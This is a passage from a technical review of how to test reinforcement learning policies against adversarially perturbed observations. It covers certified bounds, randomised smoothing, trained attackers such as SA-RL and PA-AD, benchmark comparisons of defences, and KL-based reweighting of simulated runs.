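V(working) = 0.9 × [1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V(working) + 0.1 × V(broken))] + 0.1 × [−0.2 + 0.9 × V(working)]

V(broken) = 0.9 × [−0.2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × V(working) + 0.5 × V(broken))] + 0.1 × [0.9 × V(broken)]

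The solution gives values of about 7.335 for a working machine and 5.526 for a broken one, down from 8.3125 and 6.4375. At these values, a false alarm gives a value 1.04 lower than a true reading would, and a missed fault gives one 0.61 lower, so the attacker does use every opportunity in both states.

False alarms lower the value of a working machine more than missed faults do. False alarms alone reduce it to 7.41, compared with 8.22 for missed faults alone. The machine works most of the time, so there are many more chances for a false alarm.

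When there are only two possible readings, the attacker has only one false reading available, so a sensor that errs at random one time in ten would do exactly the same harm. The difference Kos found between random and computed errors can arise only when there are many possible false readings to choose from.

### Why there may be no best policy

Zhang and colleagues use a system with three states to show that an optimal policy may not exist against an attacker who controls the observations. In state 1, action 1 earns no reward and leaves the system in state 1, while action 2 earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 2. In states 2 and 3, action 1 earns a reward of 1 at every step. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can show the policy any of the three readings in any state.

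Without an attacker, the best policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 elsewhere, which is worth 100 from every state. With the attacker, the same policy is worth 0 from every state, because the attacker can always choose a reading that triggers the wrong action. A policy that ignores the reading and chooses its action by coin toss is worth 50 from every state, with or without the attacker. A policy that always takes action 1 is worth 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1.

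A memoryless policy that was best from every starting state would have to match that 100 from states 2 and 3 and also earn something from state 1. To earn anything from state 1, it must sometimes take action 2 at some reading. The attacker can then show that reading in states 2 and 3 and bring their values below 100. So no memoryless policy is best from every starting state, although each has a definite worst-case value from each one. The ranking of two policies may depend on where the runs start, so the test has to specify the starting state or the probabilities of the different starting states.

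Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, reply that this problem is rare in practice. They prove that the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one under attack if no allowed false reading makes a state look like one with a different best action. They argue that states violating this condition make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks.

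The best action plausibly stays the same when a video game image changes by one brightness level, since the picture still shows where the ball is. It does not stay the same for the machine, where the two readings require opposite actions. Rare states can also matter a great deal if the run has to pass through them, as a car must pass the last point at which it can still brake. A tester can use this condition to separate two causes of a bad score. If the attack leaves the best action unchanged, the network has a defect that better training could remove. No policy that sees only the current reading can act correctly in both states if the attack makes two states with different best actions look alike.

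### A general bound on the loss

For systems too large for the recursion, Zhang and colleagues bound the loss using only the policy's response to false readings. Let D be the largest total variation distance, over all states and allowed readings, between the action probabilities at the true reading and at the false one. The loss in value from any state is then at most α × D, where

α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward)

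For the machine, γ is 0.9 and no reward exceeds 1 in size, so α = 2 × (1 + 90) = 182. The attacker changes the action with probability 0.1, so D is 0.1 and the bound is 18.2. The actual loss is 0.98. The bound is uninformative here because the machine's value is 8.31 and can never fall below −2, so the loss cannot exceed 10.31 anyway. The bound gets looser as the discount factor rises, with α reaching 19,802 at γ = 0.99. For a network that picks one action with certainty in each state, D is either 0 or 1, so the theorem gives no useful figure once a false reading can change even one action.

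The bound is loose because it assumes that each changed action loses the largest reward in the problem and has long-run consequences that few single mistakes have. A tester who can calculate the loss from each mistake can get a much tighter bound. In the nominal model, one false alarm lowers the machine's value by 1.03 and one missed fault lowers it by 0.64. The attacker causes at most 0.1 mistakes per step, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the weights of all steps sum to 10. The loss is therefore at most 0.1 × 1.03 × 10 = 1.03, so the value is at least 7.28, which is only 0.05 below the true worst case.

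For a neural network, the cost of each mistake is an estimate and may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues use their theorem mainly to justify penalising changes in the action probabilities during training, and the size of the constant hardly matters for that purpose.

### Bounding a network's outputs over a box of readings

If each pixel in an image can change slightly, the image has far too many possible versions to test one by one. These versions form a box, with one range per pixel, and a tester can calculate limits on the network's outputs that hold everywhere in the box.

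Suppose a small network uses a single input x to decide whether to run a machine or order a repair. Its two hidden units output A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, 2x − 1). The network runs the machine if the margin, A − 2B − 0.1, is positive and orders a repair otherwise. At x = 0.5, A is 0.5 and B is 0, so the margin is 0.4 and the machine runs. Could an error of up to 0.1 in x change this decision?

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, uses the range of each layer's inputs to bound its outputs. With x between 0.4 and 0.6, A is between 0.4 and 0.6, and B is between 0 and 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.1, which does not settle whether it can be negative. This bound is too pessimistic because it combines the value of A at x = 0.4 with the value of B at x = 0.6, and x cannot have both values at once.

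A convex relaxation accounts for the shared input. The kink in unit B makes exact calculation hard, so the tester replaces the kinked function with a straight line that lies on or above it throughout the range. Here that line is x − 0.4, so the margin is at least x − 2 × (x − 0.4) − 0.1 = 0.7 − x, which is at least 0.1 for every x up to 0.6. Because the margin stays positive, no error within the budget can change the decision. In this case 0.1 is also the true minimum. In large networks the lines lie some way above the kinks, and these gaps add up from layer to layer, so the bound is below the true minimum.

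Zhang and colleagues estimate that computing interval bounds takes about twice as long as running the network once. They use a tighter combination that takes a few times as long. For a network that scores each action and takes the highest, they bound how far any other action's score can rise above the chosen action's score. If that bound is zero or less for every other action, the policy's choice is safe at that step.

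If every choice in a run is safe, the attacked run is identical to the original and earns the same return. If even one step is unsafe, this is no longer guaranteed, and the tester must check what follows from each action the attacker could cause. With two possible actions at each of 30 unsafe steps, there are about a billion runs to check.

Zhang and colleagues tested networks they had trained with such relaxations on four Atari games, with 50 episodes per game. The attack can change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. It repeatedly moves the image in a harmful direction and then brings it back within this limit. The attack column gives the lower of the scores after 10 and 50 repetitions.

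| Game | Score without attack | Score under attack | Share of actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235.4 | 1,232.4 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

In Pong and Freeway, the certified return equals the attacked return for the episodes tested. Zhang and colleagues point out that this result covers only those starting conditions. However, if the starts were independent random draws, fifty fully certified episodes out of fifty show with 95% confidence that at least 94% of all starts give fully certified runs.

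BankHeist has no certified return despite its high share of safe actions. A run of 1,000 decisions would contain about 16 unsafe ones, and even with only two possible actions at each, the run could continue in about 65,000 ways. In RoadRunner the attack did no measurable damage, but about half the actions lack a guarantee, and the table does not show whether a better attack exists.

A low share of certified actions is weak evidence of fragility. Zhang and colleagues also trained a Pong network against attacks instead of relaxations. It too scored 21 under attack, but they could not certify any of its actions. Training with relaxations teaches a network to keep those particular bounds tight, so a network trained any other way may be robust and still fail this test. Training with relaxations can also lower a policy's score. The certified Freeway policy scores 30, whereas an ordinary network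 scores 34 when not attacked.

Policies with continuous actions, such as motor torques, nearly always change their output a little when the reading changes. A relaxation can bound this change, but a guarantee on the return also requires a bound on how the changed torque affects the robot, which can't be derived from the network's weights. CARRL (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2020), which picks the action with the highest guaranteed score over the box, has the same problem. Kumar, Levine and Feizi object in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that CARRL's guarantee covers only the network's own estimate of the return, which can be wrong.

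### Adding noise to the readings

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the weights. Before each decision, the policy adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the reading. If the attacker shifts the reading by δ, the distribution of the noisy reading also shifts by δ. When δ is small compared with σ, the original and shifted distributions overlap heavily, so anything computed from the noisy reading has a similar distribution in both cases.

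If an attack shifts a normally distributed reading with standard deviation σ by δ, the total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions is 2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a shift of half a standard deviation this is 0.197, so the attack can't change the probability of any outcome by more than about 20 percentage points, whatever the network does with the reading. A tighter bound is that an outcome with probability p without the attack has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ) under it. For the same shift, an outcome that was 90% likely stays at least 78% likely.

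The guarantee covers only the policy with the noise added. Suppose a sensor reads 0 when the machine works and 1 when it is broken, and the policy orders a repair when the reading is above 0.5. Without noise, errors below 0.5 don't change any action, and the value stays at 8.31. If errors can be slightly larger than 0.5, the attacker can falsify every reading and the value falls to −2. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, the policy misreads the state 2.3% of the time even without an attack, which lowers the value to 8.09. Shifts of up to 0.1 per step lower it to 7.78, and shifts of up to 0.5 lower it to 3.39. The noisy policy is worse when the allowed errors are small and far better when they are large, so the worst-case value of one version is not a reliable estimate of the other's.

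### Certifying the return of a whole run

Over many steps, an attacker can choose each perturbation after seeing how the policy responded to earlier noisy readings. The noisy readings of the whole run then no longer follow a shifted bell curve, so the argument for a single reading fails. Kumar and colleagues fixed the argument in June 2021. Their budget B limits the combined size of all perturbations in a run, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. An error of constant size e over T steps uses e × √T of the budget, so a budget of 0.2 covers errors of 0.02 at each of 100 steps.

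The proof first shows that an attacker gains nothing by randomising. It then shows that no attacker, even an adaptive one, can do more harm than an attacker in the worst possible task who spends the whole budget on one coordinate of the first reading. So if a run meets some requirement, such as a return of at least 200, with probability p when there is no attack, it meets it with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) under any attack within the budget B.

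To certify an average return, the tester applies this formula at several thresholds. Suppose each run returns 0, 100 or 200, with a 95% chance of at least 100 and an 80% chance of 200. The mean is 100 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.80 = 175. With B equal to half of σ, the two probabilities are at least 0.874 and 0.634, which certifies a mean of 151. The certified mean is 118 with B equal to σ, and 48 with B equal to twice σ. The tester estimates the original probabilities from a finite number of simulated runs and so replaces each with a lower confidence limit. The certificate then holds with, say, 99% confidence instead of certainty.

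More noise (a larger σ) makes B/σ smaller but also makes the policy perform worse, so the best σ for a given budget B has to be found by trial.

Kumar and colleagues prove that their bound is tight, meaning that some task and policy attain it, but it may be loose for a particular task. In Pong, a large error in the first frame should do little harm because the ball is usually nowhere near the paddle. The formula cannot account for this because it uses only the distribution of returns. However, the method does not require the policy to choose the same action at every step as it would without errors. A Pong policy can move differently while the ball is far away and still win, whereas certificates for individual actions fail in such cases.

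Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Pong, Freeway, Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Mountain Car. In Pong and Cartpole at least, the guaranteed average of the noisy policy was higher than the average an undefended policy achieved under a practical attack. This is good evidence that the noise is worth adding, but it does not measure the gap between a policy's guaranteed average and its average under attack, because the two figures belong to different policies.

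### CROP and budgets for each step

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, published a framework in the same month that limits the perturbation at each step instead of over the run. To certify single actions, they average the network's score for each action over many noisy copies of the reading and take the action with the highest average. If the scores lie between V_min and V_max, and q₁ and q₂ are the best and second-best averages rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the action cannot change as long as the perturbation is smaller than

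r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.5, this certified radius is 0.042. Doubling the noise doubles the first factor, but it also narrows the gap between the actions' average scores. If doubling σ to 0.2 moves the averages to 0.7 and 0.6, the radius drops to 0.027. Wu and colleagues conclude that each task and training algorithm has its own best noise level. The range of a network's scores is not known in advance, so they estimate it from a large set of states and clip any score that falls outside.

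One of CROP's two kinds of bound on the return treats the return as a function of the whole sequence of perturbations and adds noise to that sequence, much as Kumar and colleagues do. A per-step budget of ε becomes a combined budget of ε × √H over H steps, which is about 14 times ε at 200 steps, so the bound weakens quickly in long runs. Because the function takes a fixed sequence as input, the argument covers perturbations chosen before the run more clearly than ones that react to it. Wu and colleagues describe their bound on the mean return as loose and prefer a bound on a percentile, such as the median.

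The other kind is a search. Wherever the certified radius is smaller than the budget, the search branches into every action the attacker could cause, and the lowest return over all branches is the certificate. Limiting the branches and the length of the run makes this enumeration manageable, though Zhang and colleagues considered it impractical.

Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training algorithms, most of them designed for robustness, in two Atari games (Pong and Freeway), a highway driving task and CartPole. The ranking of the algorithms depended on the task. RadialRL, for example, had the best certificates on Freeway. In Pong the certified radius rose and fell periodically during play, so an attacker with a limited number of perturbations could save them for moments when the radius was small. Wu and colleagues also attacked the certified policies and report that the results were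 often close to the certified bounds. This agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, because it means that neither the attack nor the proof could be improved much.

### From average returns to risk-sensitive ones

Applying the formula at a list of thresholds wastes some information in the returns. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Mu and colleagues, instead bounds the mean directly. It finds the lowest mean among all distributions of runs within a certain divergence of the unattacked one. The limit on divergence is large enough to include every attack within the budget. This search over infinitely many distributions is equivalent to a problem with only two unknown numbers, which the tester can solve using runs of the unattacked noisy policy.

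Li and colleagues later extended this method to the exponential utility, which is (1/β) × log(mean of exp(β × return)) with β negative. For a policy that returns 0 or 2 with equal probability, the mean return is 1, but the utility at β = −1 is 0.57. Their algorithm solves the two-number problem on a small sample of runs, then estimates the bound at that solution from a larger, fresh sample. It subtracts a safety margin so that the result holds with 99% confidence. With 10,000 runs, the margin is 1.6% of the range of the averaged quantity.

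Their derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, which would be a serious restriction on its own. Kumar and colleagues' lemma appears to remove this restriction. It shows that an attacker who spreads the same budget over the run, responding to events, cannot shift the distribution of outcomes further than one who uses it all on the first observation.

Li and colleagues tested policies for Lunar Lander (with noise of 0.05), CartPole (0.2) and a machine replacement problem (0.5), and plotted the certified values for budgets between 0 and 1. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certificates than policies trained on the mean, especially at large budgets, even when the certificate was for the mean. However, too much caution lowered the certificates. In Lunar Lander, the certificates for the mean improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to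 −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

In the replacement problem, maintenance costs 2 and replacing a machine in the last stage of wear costs 5. The cautious policies order maintenance earlier. Li and colleagues argue that misreading the level of wear then changes the decision less often, while an overly cautious policy adds the cost of unnecessary maintenance.

The Lunar Lander results at large budgets deserve some suspicion. With that task's noise level of 0.05, a budget of 0.1 lets an attacker move up to 68% of the probability from good runs to bad ones, and a budget of 0.2 lets it move up to 95%. At a budget of 0.2, the figure is 38% for CartPole's noise level and 16% for the replacement problem's. For most of the Lunar Lander range, the certificate therefore depends almost entirely on the worst returns in the sample. Risk-averse training improves those returns, which may explain much of its advantage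 there even if the policy is no less sensitive to false readings.

Li and colleagues report no attacks on the policies they certified, so the gap between their lower bounds and the true worst case is unknown. Raising the lower bounds may close part of this gap, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) attempts this by training policies for a larger certified radius. If a policy is already trained, the tester can attack its noisy version within the same budget and compare the result with the certificate.

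## Trained attackers, and how weak ones inflate the score

An attack score is only as reliable as the search for harmful readings that produced it, and for most neural policies a search is the only practical option. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that many papers use as a test, each reading consists of 17 continuous numbers. Dividing each number into ten levels would give 10¹⁷ states, far too many for the exact recursion.

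### Four ways to search

The simplest search looks for the largest change in the current action. In each state, the tester starts near the true reading, follows the gradient towards readings at which the policy acts differently, and clips the result to the budget. This requires the policy's weights but no training, and it doesn't account for whether the new action is harmful.

Robust Sarsa also estimates how harmful an action would be. The tester first uses Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, to train a value function, which estimates the return from taking a given action now and following the fixed policy afterwards. The "robust" part is a penalty that keeps these estimates from jumping when the action changes slightly, so that their gradients are a better guide. In each state, the tester then looks for the reading that makes the policy take the action with the lowest estimated value.

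*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, a method now known as SA-RL. The attacker is a second neural network that receives the true state at each step and outputs a change to every number in the reading. The software clips these changes to the budget. The attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's. SA-RL needs no access to the policy's weights, because it only has to run the policy.

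The attacker's task gets harder as readings get larger. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents PA-AD, a method that divides the task into two parts. A trained network, the "director", picks a harmful action. A fixed procedure, the "actor", then uses the policy's gradients to find an allowed reading that brings the policy's action as close as possible to that target. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a reading has 111 numbers and an action has eight, so the director has much less to learn than an SA-RL attacker.

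SA-RL and PA-AD would both find the worst case if training produced the best possible attacker, but it rarely does. Sun and colleagues trained both attackers for the same number of steps on the Atari game Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 of the brightness range. SA-RL lowered the score from 21 to 20, while PA-AD lowered it to −21, the worst possible result. Even the one-step gradient attack of Huang and colleagues lowered it to −10. Testing with SA-RL alone would therefore have made the policy look robust, even though it can lose every point.

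The gaps are also large in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which policies control jointed figures and earn most of their reward by moving forward. Sun and colleagues attacked policies trained without any defence, running 50 episodes per attack. The budget is the maximum change allowed to any single number in the reading.

| Task (budget) | No attack | Random noise | Largest change | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
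|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker (0.05) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Random noise lowers the HalfCheetah policy's score by 23%, and the Robust Sarsa attack lowers it by 93%. Zhang and colleagues show that Robust Sarsa makes the runner stop, whereas the SA-RL attacker makes it run the wrong way, which gives it a negative score.

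Against a policy trained to resist attacks, a weak search can raise the score. Zhang and colleagues had earlier trained an Ant policy with a penalty on changes in its action, a defence called SA-Reg. The policy scored 4,292 without an attack and 4,662 under the largest-change search. The budget always allows the attacker to leave the reading unchanged, so a search that ends above the unattacked score has failed. Robust Sarsa lowered the same policy's score to 3,412, SA-RL to 2,511 and PA-AD to −1,296.

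### Why a one-step search can miss the worst case

Sun and colleagues prove that an attack can do as much harm as possible at every step and still miss the worst case. Their proof is an example with two states in which the policy makes a decision.

In state 1, the policy has a 0.5 probability of stopping, which earns 5, and a 0.5 probability of going on to state 2. In state 2, it has a 0.9 probability of taking a good action, which earns 10, and a 0.1 probability of taking a bad action, which earns nothing. There is no discounting, so state 2 is worth 9 and state 1 is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7. Suppose false readings can shift the action probabilities by up to 0.4 in state 1 and up to 0.8 in state 2.

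A one-step attack makes the best action less likely in each state. In state 2, it cuts the probability of the good action to 0.1, so the state is worth only 1. In state 1, going on looks worth 9 and stopping is worth 5, so the attack cuts the probability of going on to 0.1. State 1 is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

In state 1, the worst attack raises the probability of going on to 0.9, rather than lowering it, because state 2 is worth only 1 once the attacker is active there. The policy's value is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. If the owner requires a value of 4, a test that uses the one-step attack will pass a policy that should fail.

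Robust Sarsa makes the same mistake in this example. Its value function assumes that the policy acts normally after the current step, so it values state 2 at 9. The largest-change search could move the probability from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9, since both changes are equally large. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can find the trap, because its runs through state 2 end with low returns for the policy.

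A value function can also avoid the mistake if it assumes that the attack continues. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) train one as part of WocaR-RL, the defence they present in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. They first use a relaxation of the network to bound the actions that false readings could cause in the next state. The training target is the current reward plus the discounted value of the most harmful of those actions. An exact solution would be a certificate, because the bounds include every action an attacker could cause. In practice, a fitted network only approximates that solution, and its estimates can be too high or too low. In the paper's plots, the estimates rise and fall with the scores under attack but are on a different scale. A tester could train such a network for a finished policy and use it to guide an attack, but its estimates would not be guarantees.

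### Settings can matter as much as the method

Even a good attack method can be almost harmless if settings such as the learning rate are badly chosen. Sun and colleagues ran SA-RL on the Walker policy with 216 combinations of settings. Only one lowered the score to between 1,000 and 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, which is about what the policy scores without an attack. With PA-AD, about 10% of settings lowered the score to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000. Trying ten random settings would have had roughly a 90% chance of getting the score below 2,000 with PA-AD, compared with about 5% with SA-RL.

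In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested whether attack settings that work against one policy also work against others. They trained policies with six defences and attacked each with 432 combinations of PA-AD settings. For each defence they listed the most damaging 5%, about 22 settings, and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity (the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one). Two lists of 22 that share four settings would score 0.1. The lists overlapped little, so an attacker tuned on one policy may be weak against another.

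Some of the mismatch could be due to chance, because many settings may do almost equal damage and change rank between training runs. Comparing lists from repeated runs against the same defence would show how much is due to chance, but Andam and colleagues do not report that comparison. Either way, testers should tune the attacker afresh for every policy.

Andam and colleagues therefore used 2,328 trained attackers per policy, compared with the 30 to 200 that they say is typical of earlier work. They used three attackers for each of 776 combinations of settings, of which 432 were for PA-AD, 200 for SA-RL and 144 for Robust Sarsa. They scored every attacker over 1,000 episodes.

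Testing the six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment, not counting training the policies and choosing among them. That is about 36 minutes per attacker and 1,382 CPU-hours per defence. A 64-core machine could test one defence in a little under a day.

### Six defences under 2,328 attackers

Two of the six defences change the training objective. SA-Reg penalises changes in the action, and Radial trains on a bound on the loss under false readings. Two others alternate between training the policy and training an attacker against it, which is an SA-RL attacker in SA-ATLA and a PA-AD attacker in PA-ATLA. WocaR-RL favours actions with a high estimated value under continuing attack. The sixth, Advis, is Andam and colleagues' own method, which estimates the return under attack from ordinary training runs. On HalfCheetah with a budget of 0.15, the most damaging attacker of each kind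 gave these scores:

| Defence | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | 4,111 |

WocaR-RL has the highest score without an attack and the lowest under attack. Its lowest score is also the worst of the six on the other two tasks, at 596 on Hopper and 185 on Walker. Advis's lowest score is the best of the six on all three tasks, at 4,111, 1,569 and 2,155. The tradeoff on Hopper is a lower score without an attack, 2,600 compared with 3,555 for SA-Reg.

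Finding the lowest score in every case took more than one kind of attacker. Across the six defences and three tasks, Robust Sarsa found the lowest score in ten of the 18 cases, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one. Robust Sarsa did this even though it had the fewest attackers and cannot plan ahead. PA-AD made up more than half of the attackers, and Sun and colleagues had found it the strongest in most of their tests. A method can work well in practice even if it provably misses the worst case in some example, so Robust Sarsa is worth running even when a trained attacker is available.

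These results, in which a policy also called WocaR-RL runs slightly backwards on HalfCheetah, are very different from those Liang and colleagues reported four years earlier, in 2022. They tested WocaR-RL on Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant with the same three kinds of trained attacker plus the largest-change search. They reported that it often had the best final scores of the defences they compared, especially under PA-AD, and kept a competitive score without an attack.

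### How far the comparison goes

The policies differ because Andam and colleagues rewrote every defence from scratch and used a newer version of the simulator. They say the original WocaR-RL code left out a weighting described in the paper and bounded the policy's actions for a fixed perturbation of 0.01 in every task. Their version gradually raises the perturbation to the full budget, which is 15 times as large on HalfCheetah. They also found an error that most later codebases had inherited from the original SA-Reg code. Results from the old and new code could therefore differ even under identical attacks.

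Andam and colleagues also gave every defence the same small network, with two layers of 64 units, and two million training steps. This makes the comparison equal but removes parts that some defences relied on. In the 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues, a HalfCheetah policy trained against an SA-RL attacker had a lowest score of 2,170 with a plain network. Adding memory and the SA-Reg penalty raised this to 4,806. The 2026 version of this defence, SA-ATLA, has neither and falls to 343.

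It is unclear whether the WocaR-RL policies that Andam and colleagues tested included an SA-Reg penalty. They write that they added no SA-Reg penalty to the other methods, but their pseudocode for WocaR-RL includes a weighted form of it, and the original method had such a penalty too. If they dropped it from the tested policies, the score of −89 is for a reduced version of WocaR-RL.

Andam and colleagues ran the test and also proposed one of the competing defences. They gave their own method five parallel copies of the simulator and larger batches, while the other defences had two copies. They developed several variants of their loss and found that the best one depends on the task. They also chose each defence's final training settings by its scores against the full set of attackers, then reported scores against the same set. This inflates every defence's score a little, and it inflates the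 score of the defence with the most variants the most.

Advis's first place on HalfCheetah is uncertain, because it leads Radial by only 83 points and the standard deviations of the two scores are 729 and 533. All the scores are interquartile means, which drop the best and worst quarters of the runs. An attack that ruined one run in five would therefore barely change the score, though it could greatly reduce the policy's expected return.

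The PA-AD results need one more check. The main text gives the usual objective of bringing the policy's action close to the director's target, but a formula in the appendix leaves the target out, which would turn PA-AD into a largest-change search. The omission is probably a misprint, but if the code has it too, that would explain why PA-AD did so poorly. Anyone who reuses the code should check which version it contains.

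These problems weaken the ranking of the defences much more than the finding that the tested WocaR-RL policy is fragile. A harmful perturbation within the budget counts against a policy regardless of who found it or why. A high score under attack is weaker evidence because a stronger attacker might lower it. The strongest defence in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests kept a score of 3,765 on Ant under hundreds of attackers, but later that year Sun and colleagues reduced it to 220 with the same budget. Advis has not yet been tested against attackers designed by someone trying to break it.

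### Mean, minimum and CVaR over attackers

The mean is a poor way to summarise a policy's scores against thousands of attackers. Suppose policy A scores 5,000 under 95 of 100 attackers and 0 under the other five, while policy B scores 4,000 under all of them. A has the higher mean, 4,750 against 4,000, and the higher median. But five attackers make A fail completely, and none of the 100 lowers B's score below 4,000.

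Andam and colleagues found this pattern in real scores. They compared five policies under 432 PA-AD attackers. One policy ranked first by both mean and median score, even though some attackers reduced its score almost to zero. The policy whose score never fell that far ranked lower.

The mean also depends on how many useless attackers the tester includes. Adding 100 attackers that do nothing to A raises its mean from 4,750 to 4,875, although A is no safer. The minimum stays at 0. It is also the tightest upper bound on the worst-case value that the scores can give, so it is the right figure for judging the worst an attacker can do within the budget.

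But the minimum depends on a single attacker, and the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be a little too low. Andam and colleagues therefore also report the CVaR over attackers, which is the average score under the worst attackers, taken as a stated fraction of the total. At 5%, A's CVaR is 0 and B's is 4,000. At 10%, A's rises to 2,500, because the worst ten attackers include five that do no harm. The two policies tie at 25%, and A scores higher at any larger fraction.

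On Walker, Advis beat SA-Reg when the CVaR covered at most the worst 2% of attackers, but SA-Reg was ahead at larger fractions. Andam and colleagues recommend a small fraction where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against a broad range of attacks matters too.

The CVaR over attackers means something different from the CVaR over runs. Each run has a definite probability under the model, so the policy and the model determine the worst 5% of runs. The worst 5% of attackers also depends on which settings the tester listed. Adding the 100 useless attackers to the list raises A's CVaR at 5% from 0 to 2,500. This measure can compare two policies only if the tester used the same list for both, and a published figure is of little use without the list.

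The CVaR shows how hard the damage is to find. If it is close to the minimum, many settings work, and even a careless adversary would probably succeed. Only a few settings work if it is far above the minimum. This helps in judging how likely a malicious attack is to work, but it does not raise the policy's worst-case value.

### Testing with less computing power

Most testers cannot devote 1,382 CPU-hours to one policy. Andam and colleagues tested a smaller search by attacking PA-ATLA policies with Robust Sarsa. They drew 7, 14, 28 or 56 settings at random from the ranges covered by the full grid of 144. No random draw found a stronger attack than the grid did, but larger draws came closer to the grid's strongest attacks.

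Random search therefore saves a lot of work when strong settings are reasonably common. If 5% of settings are strong, 59 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one. At 36 minutes per attacker, that takes about 35 CPU-hours. If only one setting in 216 works, as with SA-RL on Walker, a 95% chance requires about 646 draws. The tester does not know the fraction of strong settings in advance. The experiment also covered only one kind of attacker against one defence, so it does not show that 56 draws are enough in general.

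The tester does best to divide the available time among several kinds of attacker. With access to the policy's weights, PA-AD and Robust Sarsa are sensible places to start. In the Walker test, many more settings worked for PA-AD than for SA-RL. Robust Sarsa most often found the lowest score in the 2026 study, and its attackers trained for at most half as many steps as the others. Without the weights, SA-RL is the main option, and the tester should expect to try many settings.

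Showing that a policy fails usually takes far less work than supporting a claim that it is robust. Andam and colleagues used this to screen candidate policies, running 20 random attackers against each and discarding the policies that broke. A tester can likewise stop at the first attack that pushes the score below the requirement. If none does, the strength of the evidence for robustness depends on the number of attackers and the range of their settings. When comparing two policies, the tester should put equal effort into attacking each, because the policy that faces fewer attackers will tend to have the higher minimum score.

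## Reweighting simulated runs

Reweighting takes seconds because it needs only the total costs of runs the tester has already simulated, whereas training attackers can take more than a thousand CPU-hours per policy. The tester gives more weight to runs with higher total costs and less to runs with lower ones, then recomputes the average cost. The budget limits how unequal the weights may become.

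The method comes from finance, where banks simulate market prices to estimate how much a portfolio could lose. Glasserman and Xu (2014), in *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, start from a baseline price model and find how large the error in the risk estimate could be if the true model differs from the baseline by a limited amount. They measure this difference by KL divergence, so they do not have to list the ways the model might be wrong. *Non-Parametric Robust Model Risk Measurement with Path-Dependent Loss Functions* (2019) extends the theory to losses that depend on a whole price path and to a wider family of divergences. A policy's run is also a path with a cost. Sakuma (2026), in *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions*, uses these weights to score frozen hedging policies.

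### The formula and the weights

Let p_i be the nominal probability of run i and c_i its total cost. If runs are scored by return, c_i is minus the return. With N independent simulated runs, each p_i is 1/N. An alternative model gives the runs different probabilities q_i, and the tester looks for the highest expected cost among all alternatives with KL(q‖p) at most ε.

For any positive number λ, define the weights

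w_i = p_i × exp(c_i/λ) / Z, where Z is the sum over all runs of p_j × exp(c_j/λ)

Substituting these weights into the definition of KL divergence gives an identity that holds for every alternative q:

sum of q_i × c_i = λ × KL(q‖p) + λ × log Z − λ × KL(q‖w)

The first term on the right is at most λε if q is within the budget. The last term can only lower the total, because a KL divergence is never negative. The expected cost under any allowed alternative is therefore at most λε + λ log Z. This is true for every λ, so the tester looks for the λ that gives the lowest bound:

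worst-case expected cost = minimum over λ > 0 of [λε + λ × log(nominal average of exp(cost/λ))]

The minimum equals the worst case, rather than just bounding it. If λ makes KL(w‖p) equal to ε, the weights w are an allowed alternative, and their expected cost is exactly λε + λ log Z. Lam (2013) proves in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* that such a λ exists when the radius ε is small, if the costs vary and very large ones are rare enough.

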